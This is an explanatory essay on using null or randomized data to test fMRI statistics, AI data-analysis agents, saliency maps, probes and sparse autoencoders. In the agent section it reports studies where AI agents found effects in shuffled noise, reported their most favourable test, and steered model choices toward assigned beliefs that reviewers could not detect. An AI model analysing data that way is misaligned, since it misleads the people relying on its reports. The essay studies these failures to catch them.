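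Nichols made a rough estimate on his blog, NISOx, from earlier surveys of the literature. Of 40,000 papers, about 80% had original data, and 59% of those corrected for multiple tests. Of the papers that corrected, 79% used clusters, which leaves about 15,000. About 24% of these, or about 3,500 papers, used an initial threshold of 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 papers made no correction. By 2018, Nichols and his colleagues had revised the estimate for the worst cluster method to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers.

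AFNI's maintainers, in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), called the original conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they focused on the highest error rates. Flandin and Friston, in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argue that the cluster method fails only with a loose initial threshold, and that experts already knew this. Nichols accepts that the stricter threshold works much better, but he still found error rates almost always above 5%. These error rates don't identify which published findings are false. A large cluster with a *p*-value far below 0.05 could well remain significant in a better analysis, while one that barely passed might not.

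### AI agents on shuffled tables

The fMRI researchers fixed the settings of each analysis in advance, so their null runs did not cover an analyst's habit of trying several models and choosing one. Testing this habit in people is hard because they would have to analyse hundreds of null datasets without noticing that they contain no effect. AI agents that write and run their own analysis code make the test practical.

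*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, on 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent chose its own analysis and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). To make null data, the researchers shuffled each column independently, which breaks every relationship between columns.

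For each question, the agent ran 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. The runs also varied in ways that should not change a careful analyst's answer. For example, some tables had irrelevant extra columns or meaningless column names, and some questions began with a claim that the answer was yes, or that it was no.

Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It draws 100 answers at random from the 100 given on the real data, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times and passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.

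The Overlap check compares the real-data answers with those on noise. If *f* and *g* are the smoothed distributions of the two sets of answers, the overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

with *x* running from 0 to 100. The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The check passes if it is below 0.2, a cutoff that the researchers chose.

| Question | Mean answer, shuffled | Mean answer, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
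|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect teaching ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates, allowing for age, sex and tooth type? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
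| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout speed up reading for people with dyslexia? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
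| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

Failing both checks means only that the runs do not support a yes answer. The correct answer may be no, so the agent did not necessarily make a mistake.

In the schools dataset, the agent leaned towards yes, but its answers varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.9. The overlap between answers on real data and answers on noise probably comes more from low answers on the real data than from confident answers on noise, which averaged only 17.3. A user who ran the agent once could have received either conclusion. For each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave a yes. Eight of the 11 classifications became stable within 5 to 10 runs, but the mortgage question needed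 about 100.

### Planting a weak signal to test the checks

The true answers for these datasets are unknown, so Rewolinski and colleagues also tested the two checks on plasmodes, which combine real predictors with artificial outcomes. They generated the outcomes from a linear regression plus random noise, and adjusted the noise so that the signal explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcomes.

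With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks, as they should. As the signal grew, the answers generally rose and overlapped less with those on shuffled data. The answers to the questions about affairs and reading speed fell because the signal ran in the opposite direction to the one each question asked about. The simulations used 25 runs at each signal strength, so they give only a coarse detection curve.

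### How the agent found effects in noise

On shuffled data the average answer was always well below 50, but some runs gave a confident yes. Rewolinski and colleagues traced most of these to two errors. In the first, the agent misread statistical significance. In shuffled data on affairs, it found *p*-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which give no evidence of a relationship, but it concluded that children reduce affairs and answered 80.

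In the second, the agent ran several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study, but with fewer tests. On shuffled data about chimpanzees, age and help had no significant effect, but sex had a *p*-value of 0.012, and the agent answered 60.

Asking a second agent to judge how reliable each analysis was did not solve the problem. The agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a higher answer, but its estimates correlated with the actual share at only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

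### What a reviewer cannot see in the report

A competent reviewer would notice the misread *p*-values, but the final report may not show that the analysis was selective. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over 10 rounds and chose one to report.

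The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views in an earlier study. The two sides' results were almost identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents chose which models to try next. Their choice of which model to report widened the gap further.

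An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Three human experts reviewed each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them, or 78%. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, much as readers of a journal would, but not the other 99 models. A choice can be defensible on its own even if the agent made it because of the result.

Null data can expose this kind of selection. When Miao and colleagues randomly broke the link between immigration and welfare attitudes, the two sides still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. That gap had to come from the agents' choices, because the data could not have caused it. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 100 null runs would cost $168.

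However, analyses that reach opposing conclusions can have compatible estimates. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none in the same health survey. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower per 10 units of vitamin D, with *p* = 0.0006. The second reported no evidence of a link, but its 95% interval, converted to the same scale, runs from −0.050 to +0.060. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out.

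### Choosing what the shuffle preserves

Shuffling every column of a table or resetting all of a network's weights removes much more than the effect being tested. A pipeline can then give different results on real and null data because of something else that was removed.

Suppose a school tries a new teaching method in two of its four classes, each with 10 pupils. The method has no effect, but the classes differ for other reasons. For simplicity, all pupils in a class get the same score, and the four scores are 60, 62, 70 and 72. By chance, the two best classes get the new method. They average 71 and the others average 61, a difference of 10 points.

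If the analyst shuffles the method among the 40 pupils, a difference of +10 requires all 20 pupils from the better classes to be in the new-method group. Only one of about 138 billion possible assignments does this, so the method appears to work extremely well.

But the school assigned the method to whole classes, so the shuffle should do the same. There are only six ways to choose two classes out of four:

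| Classes with the new method | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| 70 and 72 | +10 |
| 62 and 72 | +2 |
| 60 and 72 | 0 |
| 62 and 70 | 0 |
| 60 and 70 | −2 |
| 60 and 62 | −10 |

A difference of +10 now occurs in one of six cases, which is weak evidence. With four classes, no result can be rarer than that, so this experiment could not have shown an improvement at the 5% level.

An agent that treated the 40 pupils as independent would pass both of Rewolinski and colleagues' checks on these data. It would confidently answer yes on the real table and usually answer no on the shuffled one, because shuffling each column breaks up the classes. If the null data kept the classes together, the same agent would find a significant difference in two of the six arrangements, a false positive rate of 33%.

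Time order causes a similar problem. Two unrelated quantities that both rise every year for six years have the same ranking, but a random shuffle of one column has only a 1 in 720 chance of reproducing it. Eklund and colleagues avoided this by leaving each scan in its original order and inventing only the task schedule.

The null data should also keep the effects of other variables on the outcome. The full shuffle in the bias audit did not, because it removed each identity's separate effect. In the tooth-loss dataset, for example, an agent might fail to adjust for age. If the humans in the data were older than the other primates, the agent could find more tooth loss in humans for that reason alone. Shuffling every column would also remove the effect of age, so the agent would answer no on the null data and the error would go unnoticed. A better null would keep the relationship between age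 and tooth loss and remove only the difference between species. Rewolinski and colleagues list nulls with more realistic relationships between variables as future work.

If the question is whether an effect is large enough to matter, the right null data can contain a small effect. For example, a school deciding whether to hire more teachers needs to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify the expense. Rewolinski and colleagues repeated their comparison with null data in which the signal explained 1% of the variation. The football and mortgage datasets had passed both checks against pure noise, but they no longer passed both because the agent's average answer was now yes on the null data as well.

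## Randomizing the network or its labels to test saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image a neural network's output depends on. If a network labels a photo as a bird, the map may highlight the beak and wings. It may also highlight the sky, which would suggest that the network has learned to associate birds with blue backgrounds. Engineers use saliency maps to look for such shortcuts, but nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network. A map that highlights the bird may look convincing only because the viewer expected to see a bird.

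*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps from a normally trained network with maps from networks that had randomized weights or had been trained on randomized labels. Nobody knows the correct map for any of these networks, but the normal network's map should differ from the others. A method that produces the same map for a normal network and a randomized one can't be showing what the normal network learned.

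### How a network produces a map

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the label that scores highest. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that label's score with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

A toy network might multiply four pixels by the weights 2, −1, 3 and 1 and add the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so replacing them with random numbers changes the map completely.

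Another method multiplies the gradient by the image. Suppose the two middle pixels are white, with a value of 1, and the outer two are black, with a value of 0. The map is then 0, −1, 3, 0. With the random weights −1, 2, −0.5 and 3, it becomes 0, 2, −0.5, 0. The two sets of weights are unrelated, but in both maps the black pixels are zero and the white ones stand out. On a handwritten digit, the shape of the digit would remain visible.

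### Two ways to erase what a network has learned

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for a trained network, then randomized the weights of its top layer, which produces the scores. They continued down the network, randomizing one more layer at each step and recomputing the maps, until every layer was random. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers the maps depended on.

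In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The weight test randomized Inception v3, a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, in 17 stages. It also covered small networks trained on MNIST digits and on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The label test used only these small networks.

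To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- **Rank correlation with signs** sorts the pixels of each map from most negative to most positive and compares the two orders.
- **Rank correlation without signs** does the same with absolute values, so a pixel that counts strongly against a label ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.
- **The structural similarity index (SSIM)** compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches.
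- **A correlation of edge directions** compares which way the edges run in each part of the two maps.

Each measure gives 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues checked the lower end of the scale by comparing gradient maps for 50 photos with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

### Results by method

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
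|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the score responds to a small change in each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the patterns in the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the image | Outline stays, signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient over dimmed copies of the image, then multiplies by the image | Outline stays, signs change |
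| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient from the top layer down and discards negative values on the way | No change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | No change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass the tests and the two guided methods fail. They also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

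Whether the two methods in the middle pass depends on how the analyst treats signs. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were kept. Ignoring signs can mislead. In the toy network, the two gradient × input maps have a rank correlation of 0.78 without signs, although they come from unrelated weights.

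The label test gave similar results, but Guided Backpropagation did somewhat better. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could have mistaken the map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a sensible explanation.

### An edge detector and a noise generator

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It doesn't use the network, so its output is the same before and after randomization, and it fails the weight test with a similarity of 1. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation.

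They explained part of the resemblance with a one-layer network. This network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get a score *l*. For a pixel *x* away from the border, nine positions of the filter cover the pixel, and the gradient is

∂*l*/∂*x* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*₉*w*₉

Here *w*ₖ is the weight that falls on the pixel when the filter is in position *k*, and *a*ₖ is 1 if the filter's result in that position is positive and 0 otherwise. In an evenly lit area the nine values of *a* are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient changes. Edges can therefore appear in the map even if the weights are random.

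At the opposite extreme, a noise generator ignores both the image and the network and returns random pixels. Its output differs every time it runs, so the similarity between its maps before and after the weights change is about 0, which is the best possible score. Passing the weight test is therefore at best a necessary condition for a good map, not a sufficient one.

Computing the map twice on the same network easily catches this particular program. But a saliency method can be noisy and still return the same map each time. In deep networks, gradients vary from pixel to pixel much as random noise does, although the calculation is deterministic. Changing the weights changes the whole pattern of noise, and a repeat run on the same network would not have shown the problem.

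### Tasks that hide the difference

A method can also fail the test when its maps are correct. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network should depend on it and a random network has nothing else to respond to. The correct maps for the two networks may therefore look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the 2018 results in this way. Many ImageNet photos have the same problem, since they show one centred object that determines the label.

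They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random network would not single out:

- In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
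- In the third, they put two small photos side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The network had to name the one that belonged to a group of five labels, and it was right about 77% of the time.

Guided Backpropagation passed in all three tasks. In the second task, its maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. In the third, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photos. The plain gradient also gave accurate maps in the last two tasks.

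Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by looking at examples, which is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. But they designed the tasks so that even the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one, so their results don't show that the method is sensitive enough for ordinary photos.

### Noisy maps and signals that survive

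*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) started from a conflict between the weight test and occlusion tests. In an occlusion test, the experimenter replaces parts of the image with a blurred copy, starting with the parts the map rates as most important. If the map is right, the network's confidence should fall quickly. On three networks, Guided Backpropagation did much better in this test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. In the weight test, Guided Backpropagation and these versions of LRP did worse than the other three methods.

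The occlusion test isn't neutral, because blurring patches produces images unlike those in the training data and the results depend on how patches are hidden, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them helped invent LRP, one of the methods the weight test ranks low. But their two explanations for the conflict between the tests rest on mathematics that others can check.

The first explanation is noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose patches are not negatively correlated, the expected SSIM is lowest when the correlation is zero, as it is for pure noise. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a method's map consists of a fixed pattern that ignores the weights, with variance *s*², plus noise that changes with the weights, with variance *n*². The correlation between the maps before and after randomization is then

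*s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

Without noise, the correlation is 1 and the method fails the test. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the method seems to pass easily, although only noise was added.

The second explanation is that randomizing the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so an accurate map should also stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16 network and randomized everything above layer 12. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the fingers of the person holding it, and the surface of the lake stayed blank. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights are.

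Strong signals also tend to remain strong after randomization. If a random layer receives one input of 10 and another of 1, and draws both weights from the same bell curve centered on zero, the larger input contributes more in about 94% of cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a group of layers and add it back in afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer inside such a group in ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels remained correlated with the original scores, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

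### Repairs to the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried three changes. The simplest is to randomize from the bottom layer up, which destroys the early signals first. Whether randomization started at the top or the bottom, the first step reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on ImageNet to about 0.1%, the level of guessing. But the maps from every method changed more when randomization started at the bottom. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order, now responded to the weights.

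The second change reduces noise by comparing averaged maps instead of single ones. The test adds slight noise to each of 50 copies of the image, computes a map for each copy, and averages the maps. If the noise in the 50 maps is independent, averaging divides its variance by 50 and raises the correlation in the calculation above from 0.1 to 0.85, which exposes the fixed pattern.

In the experiments, this made gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, as expected under the noise explanation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

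The third change drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's pixel values into 100 bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in bin *i*. Entropy is 0 if all pixels have the same value and highest if they are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

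The idea is that a random network's output is more disordered, so an accurate map of it should be too. An edge detector scores 0 because its map stays the same. A noise generator also scores about 0 because its map has equally high entropy before and after randomization, so this version no longer rewards pure noise. The weakness of this version is that entropy ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moved the highlight from the bird to the sky without changing the range of values, the score would be 0, even though the location of the highlight matters most.

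Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test, and Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No method ranked first in every setting. Randomly generated maps scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly lower than the random maps.

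They also measured how reliable each test was, by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 comparisons. The averaging and entropy versions each scored higher in 12 of the 16, but many of the differences were small, and the highest score was 0.74.

### What survives of the 2018 verdicts

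The critics agree that a map of what a network has learned should depend on the network's weights. Binder and colleagues would use the test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank methods by how much the map changes. All ten methods in Hedström and colleagues' experiments pass by that standard.

A narrower criticism of Guided Backpropagation has stronger support. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test on VGG-16 and again found that Guided Backpropagation and several related methods were insensitive to the weights of the upper layers. They also cite a supporting mathematical proof by Sixt and colleagues. Saliency maps should stay somewhat stable when the lower layers are intact, but an engineer who suspects a fault in the upper layers would still do better with another method.

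The gradient and GradCAM pass, which shows that their maps depend on the network but is little evidence that the maps are accurate. The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the signs are kept. These results may not hold for other kinds of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text. They also confirmed that multiplying by the input keeps maps similar whatever the weights are.

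Researchers can also design a saliency method to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a change to gradient × input and LRP that uses the gradients for all the labels, not only the chosen one, and blanks out pixels it treats as irrelevant. Both methods pass with this change, but the paper claims only that the maps are "possibly" better. It also calls for subtler tests, because randomizing a layer or training on corrupted data is a drastic change.

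Researchers still use the test in its original order. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). Randomizing the weights changed HiT's maps greatly, which is evidence that the maps depend on the weights. However, noisy maps would have changed greatly too.

### Training a network to rely on a false cue

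Randomization removes what a network has learned, while a positive check plants a feature for it to learn, so that the experimenter knows what the saliency map should highlight. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto sky and all the dogs onto bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned to use the backgrounds, they showed it backgrounds with no animals, and it gave the label paired with the background 97% of the time.

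They then compared the maps of 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer. The first marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with this version, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08. The second weighted the background by the map each method produced for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with this version.

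The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the known answer came partly from the method under test. VarGrad, one of the two SmoothGrad variants, scored highest on the second version and 0.08 on the first. Its maps were consistent with each other but did not resemble an evenly marked background.

In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues planted another fault by flipping 10% of the training labels. For each mislabelled image, they compared the map from the network trained on the flipped labels with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would have been little help in finding the wrong labels.

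A planted cue can also help decide between tests that disagree, as randomization and occlusion do. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trained a network on a known false cue, then checked whether the paper's own tests of saliency methods would lead a user to a method that reveals such cues.

### Maps that highlight a cue the network ignores

A saliency map might highlight a planted cue even when the network ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore added a control for this possibility. They used knee X-rays, photos of dog breeds, and hand X-rays from which a network estimates the child's age group. In each collection, they planted a cue in the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

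To check the plant, they added the cue to images that a network had not assigned to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and as normal if every cue switched fewer than 10%. The table compares the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Each cell gives the SSIM for a network that relies on the tag, then for a normal network.

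| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers are nearly as high as the first, and for the gradient on dog breeds, the map matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the network relied on it.

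Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization tests in 2018, gave the highest scores for networks that relied on the tag. It also gave high scores for normal networks, so Adebayo and colleagues describe it as more prone to false alarms. But the difference between its scores for the two kinds of network was larger than the gradient's in all three collections. A method's result in the weight test was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would distinguish them.

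With the blurred background, none of the four methods reliably showed that the network depended on the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who does not know what the cue is and has only images without it. They compared the two networks' maps of untagged hand X-rays. Guided Backpropagation maps had an SSIM of 0.75, so the maps from the network that relied on the tag looked much like those from the normal one. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.35 and 0.39. Those maps differed more, but noisy maps from two separately trained networks could differ even if neither network relied on a cue, and an engineer with only one network would have nothing to compare it with.

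### Whether people notice the cue

The pipeline also includes the person who reads the map. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with a network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. For a normal network, the median rating was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, respectively.

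Most participants noticed that the second network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. They more firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may be specific to dog breeds, which people can often recognise without help.

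The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of two groups was told that the network might rely on a false cue. The study tested SmoothGrad and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a label depends on a user-defined concept, such as the presence of a tag. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5.

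| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network relying on cue, no warning | Network relying on cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influence functions lowered the rating of the normal network by as much. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty network a median below 3. TCAV can test only for concepts that someone thinks to define, and in the computer experiments it missed the blurred background even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it directly.

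## Testing probes, autoencoders and circuits on networks with known contents

Saliency maps concern a network's input, while other methods are meant to describe what happens in its layers. Researchers use probes to look for a chosen property in the activations, sparse autoencoders to look for properties that nobody chose in advance, and circuit-finding methods to look for the components that carry out a particular computation. Nobody knows the full contents of an ordinary trained network, so researchers test these methods on networks and artificial activations whose contents they control.

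### Random labels for words

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations and is right 95% of the time. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the probe could score well by memorising the usual one for each word, as long as the activations identify the word.

Shuffling the labels of individual examples, as in the deception example, would not expose this. "Cat" would be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so a memorised list would be useless and the probe would do no better than chance on new text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, attach the random labels to words instead of examples. "Cat" might get label 17 in every sentence, in the training text and the test text alike. The network never learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising.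 Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and use it to compute the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In a hypothetical example, a large probe might score 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while a simple probe scores 95% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the simple one. The simple probe's result is better evidence about the network, because memorising explains less of the probe's accuracy.

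### Sentiment in a random network

A control task replaces the labels, but a probe can also be tested by replacing the network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave random weights to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on the activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is the same kind of false positive as the salmon scan, since a network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment.

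A random network still passes on information about its input. Each word enters BERT as its own fixed list of numbers, and the random layers transform that list by the same rules every time. The network's outputs for two reviews that contain "awful" therefore share a pattern, and the probe can learn from labelled examples that this pattern goes with negative reviews. Méloux and colleagues give this explanation for parts of speech, and it presumably holds for sentiment too.

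Chance is therefore too low a bar for a probe. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with *B* random copies that have the same architecture. The researcher trains a new probe on each copy and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are just enough for a test at the 5% level, since 1/21 is 0.048. They tried the test on three tasks, with 100 random copies each time:

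| What the probe predicts | Network | What they randomized | Layers that beat the random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, a small language model | The layers, but not the word embeddings | The final layers, clearly |

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified sentiment far better than random guessing. At the usual 5% threshold, failing the new test would mean that at least five of the 100 random copies did as well as the trained network. This doesn't show that BERT encodes nothing about sentiment. The probes were trained on only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have made it significant.

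In the third task, the null replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept Pythia's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. These embeddings already contain some geography. Before any layer had processed them, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Because both networks had the same embeddings, the difference between their results measures what the trained layers add.

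### Readable is not the same as used

A network can carry information that it never uses. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, one for how positive a review is and one for its length, and the next layer computes its output from the first number alone. A probe can read the length perfectly, but changing that number would not change the output. According to Méloux and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that probes pick up properties that a network inherits from its word embeddings and then ignores.

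If the deception researcher's probe did better on her model than on 100 random copies, she would know that training had put the information there, but she still wouldn't know whether the model relies on it. To find out, she would have to remove or change that information in the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

### What a sparse autoencoder looks for

A probe can find only what its labels describe, whereas sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations and has many more concepts than dimensions. This works only if few concepts are active at once, because otherwise the overlapping directions would interfere with each other.

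A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where the *d*ⱼ are directions that it learns and the *z*ⱼ, called latents, say how strongly each direction is present. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the latents from the activation, and the other, the decoder, holds the directions. Training pushes the sum close to the original activation while keeping almost all the latents at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that switch a latent on and give it a name. Early work found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms, for example.

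The claim being tested is that these directions are the ones the network itself uses. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few latents, and researchers have assumed that this will produce the right directions.

### Planting 3,200 directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that assumption on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by summing about 20 of them with slightly varying strengths, so the data fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They sized the autoencoders to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

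Korznikov and colleagues compared four popular sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 over a batch. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, and Matryoshka requires the first latents to work as a smaller autoencoder on their own. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest learned one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

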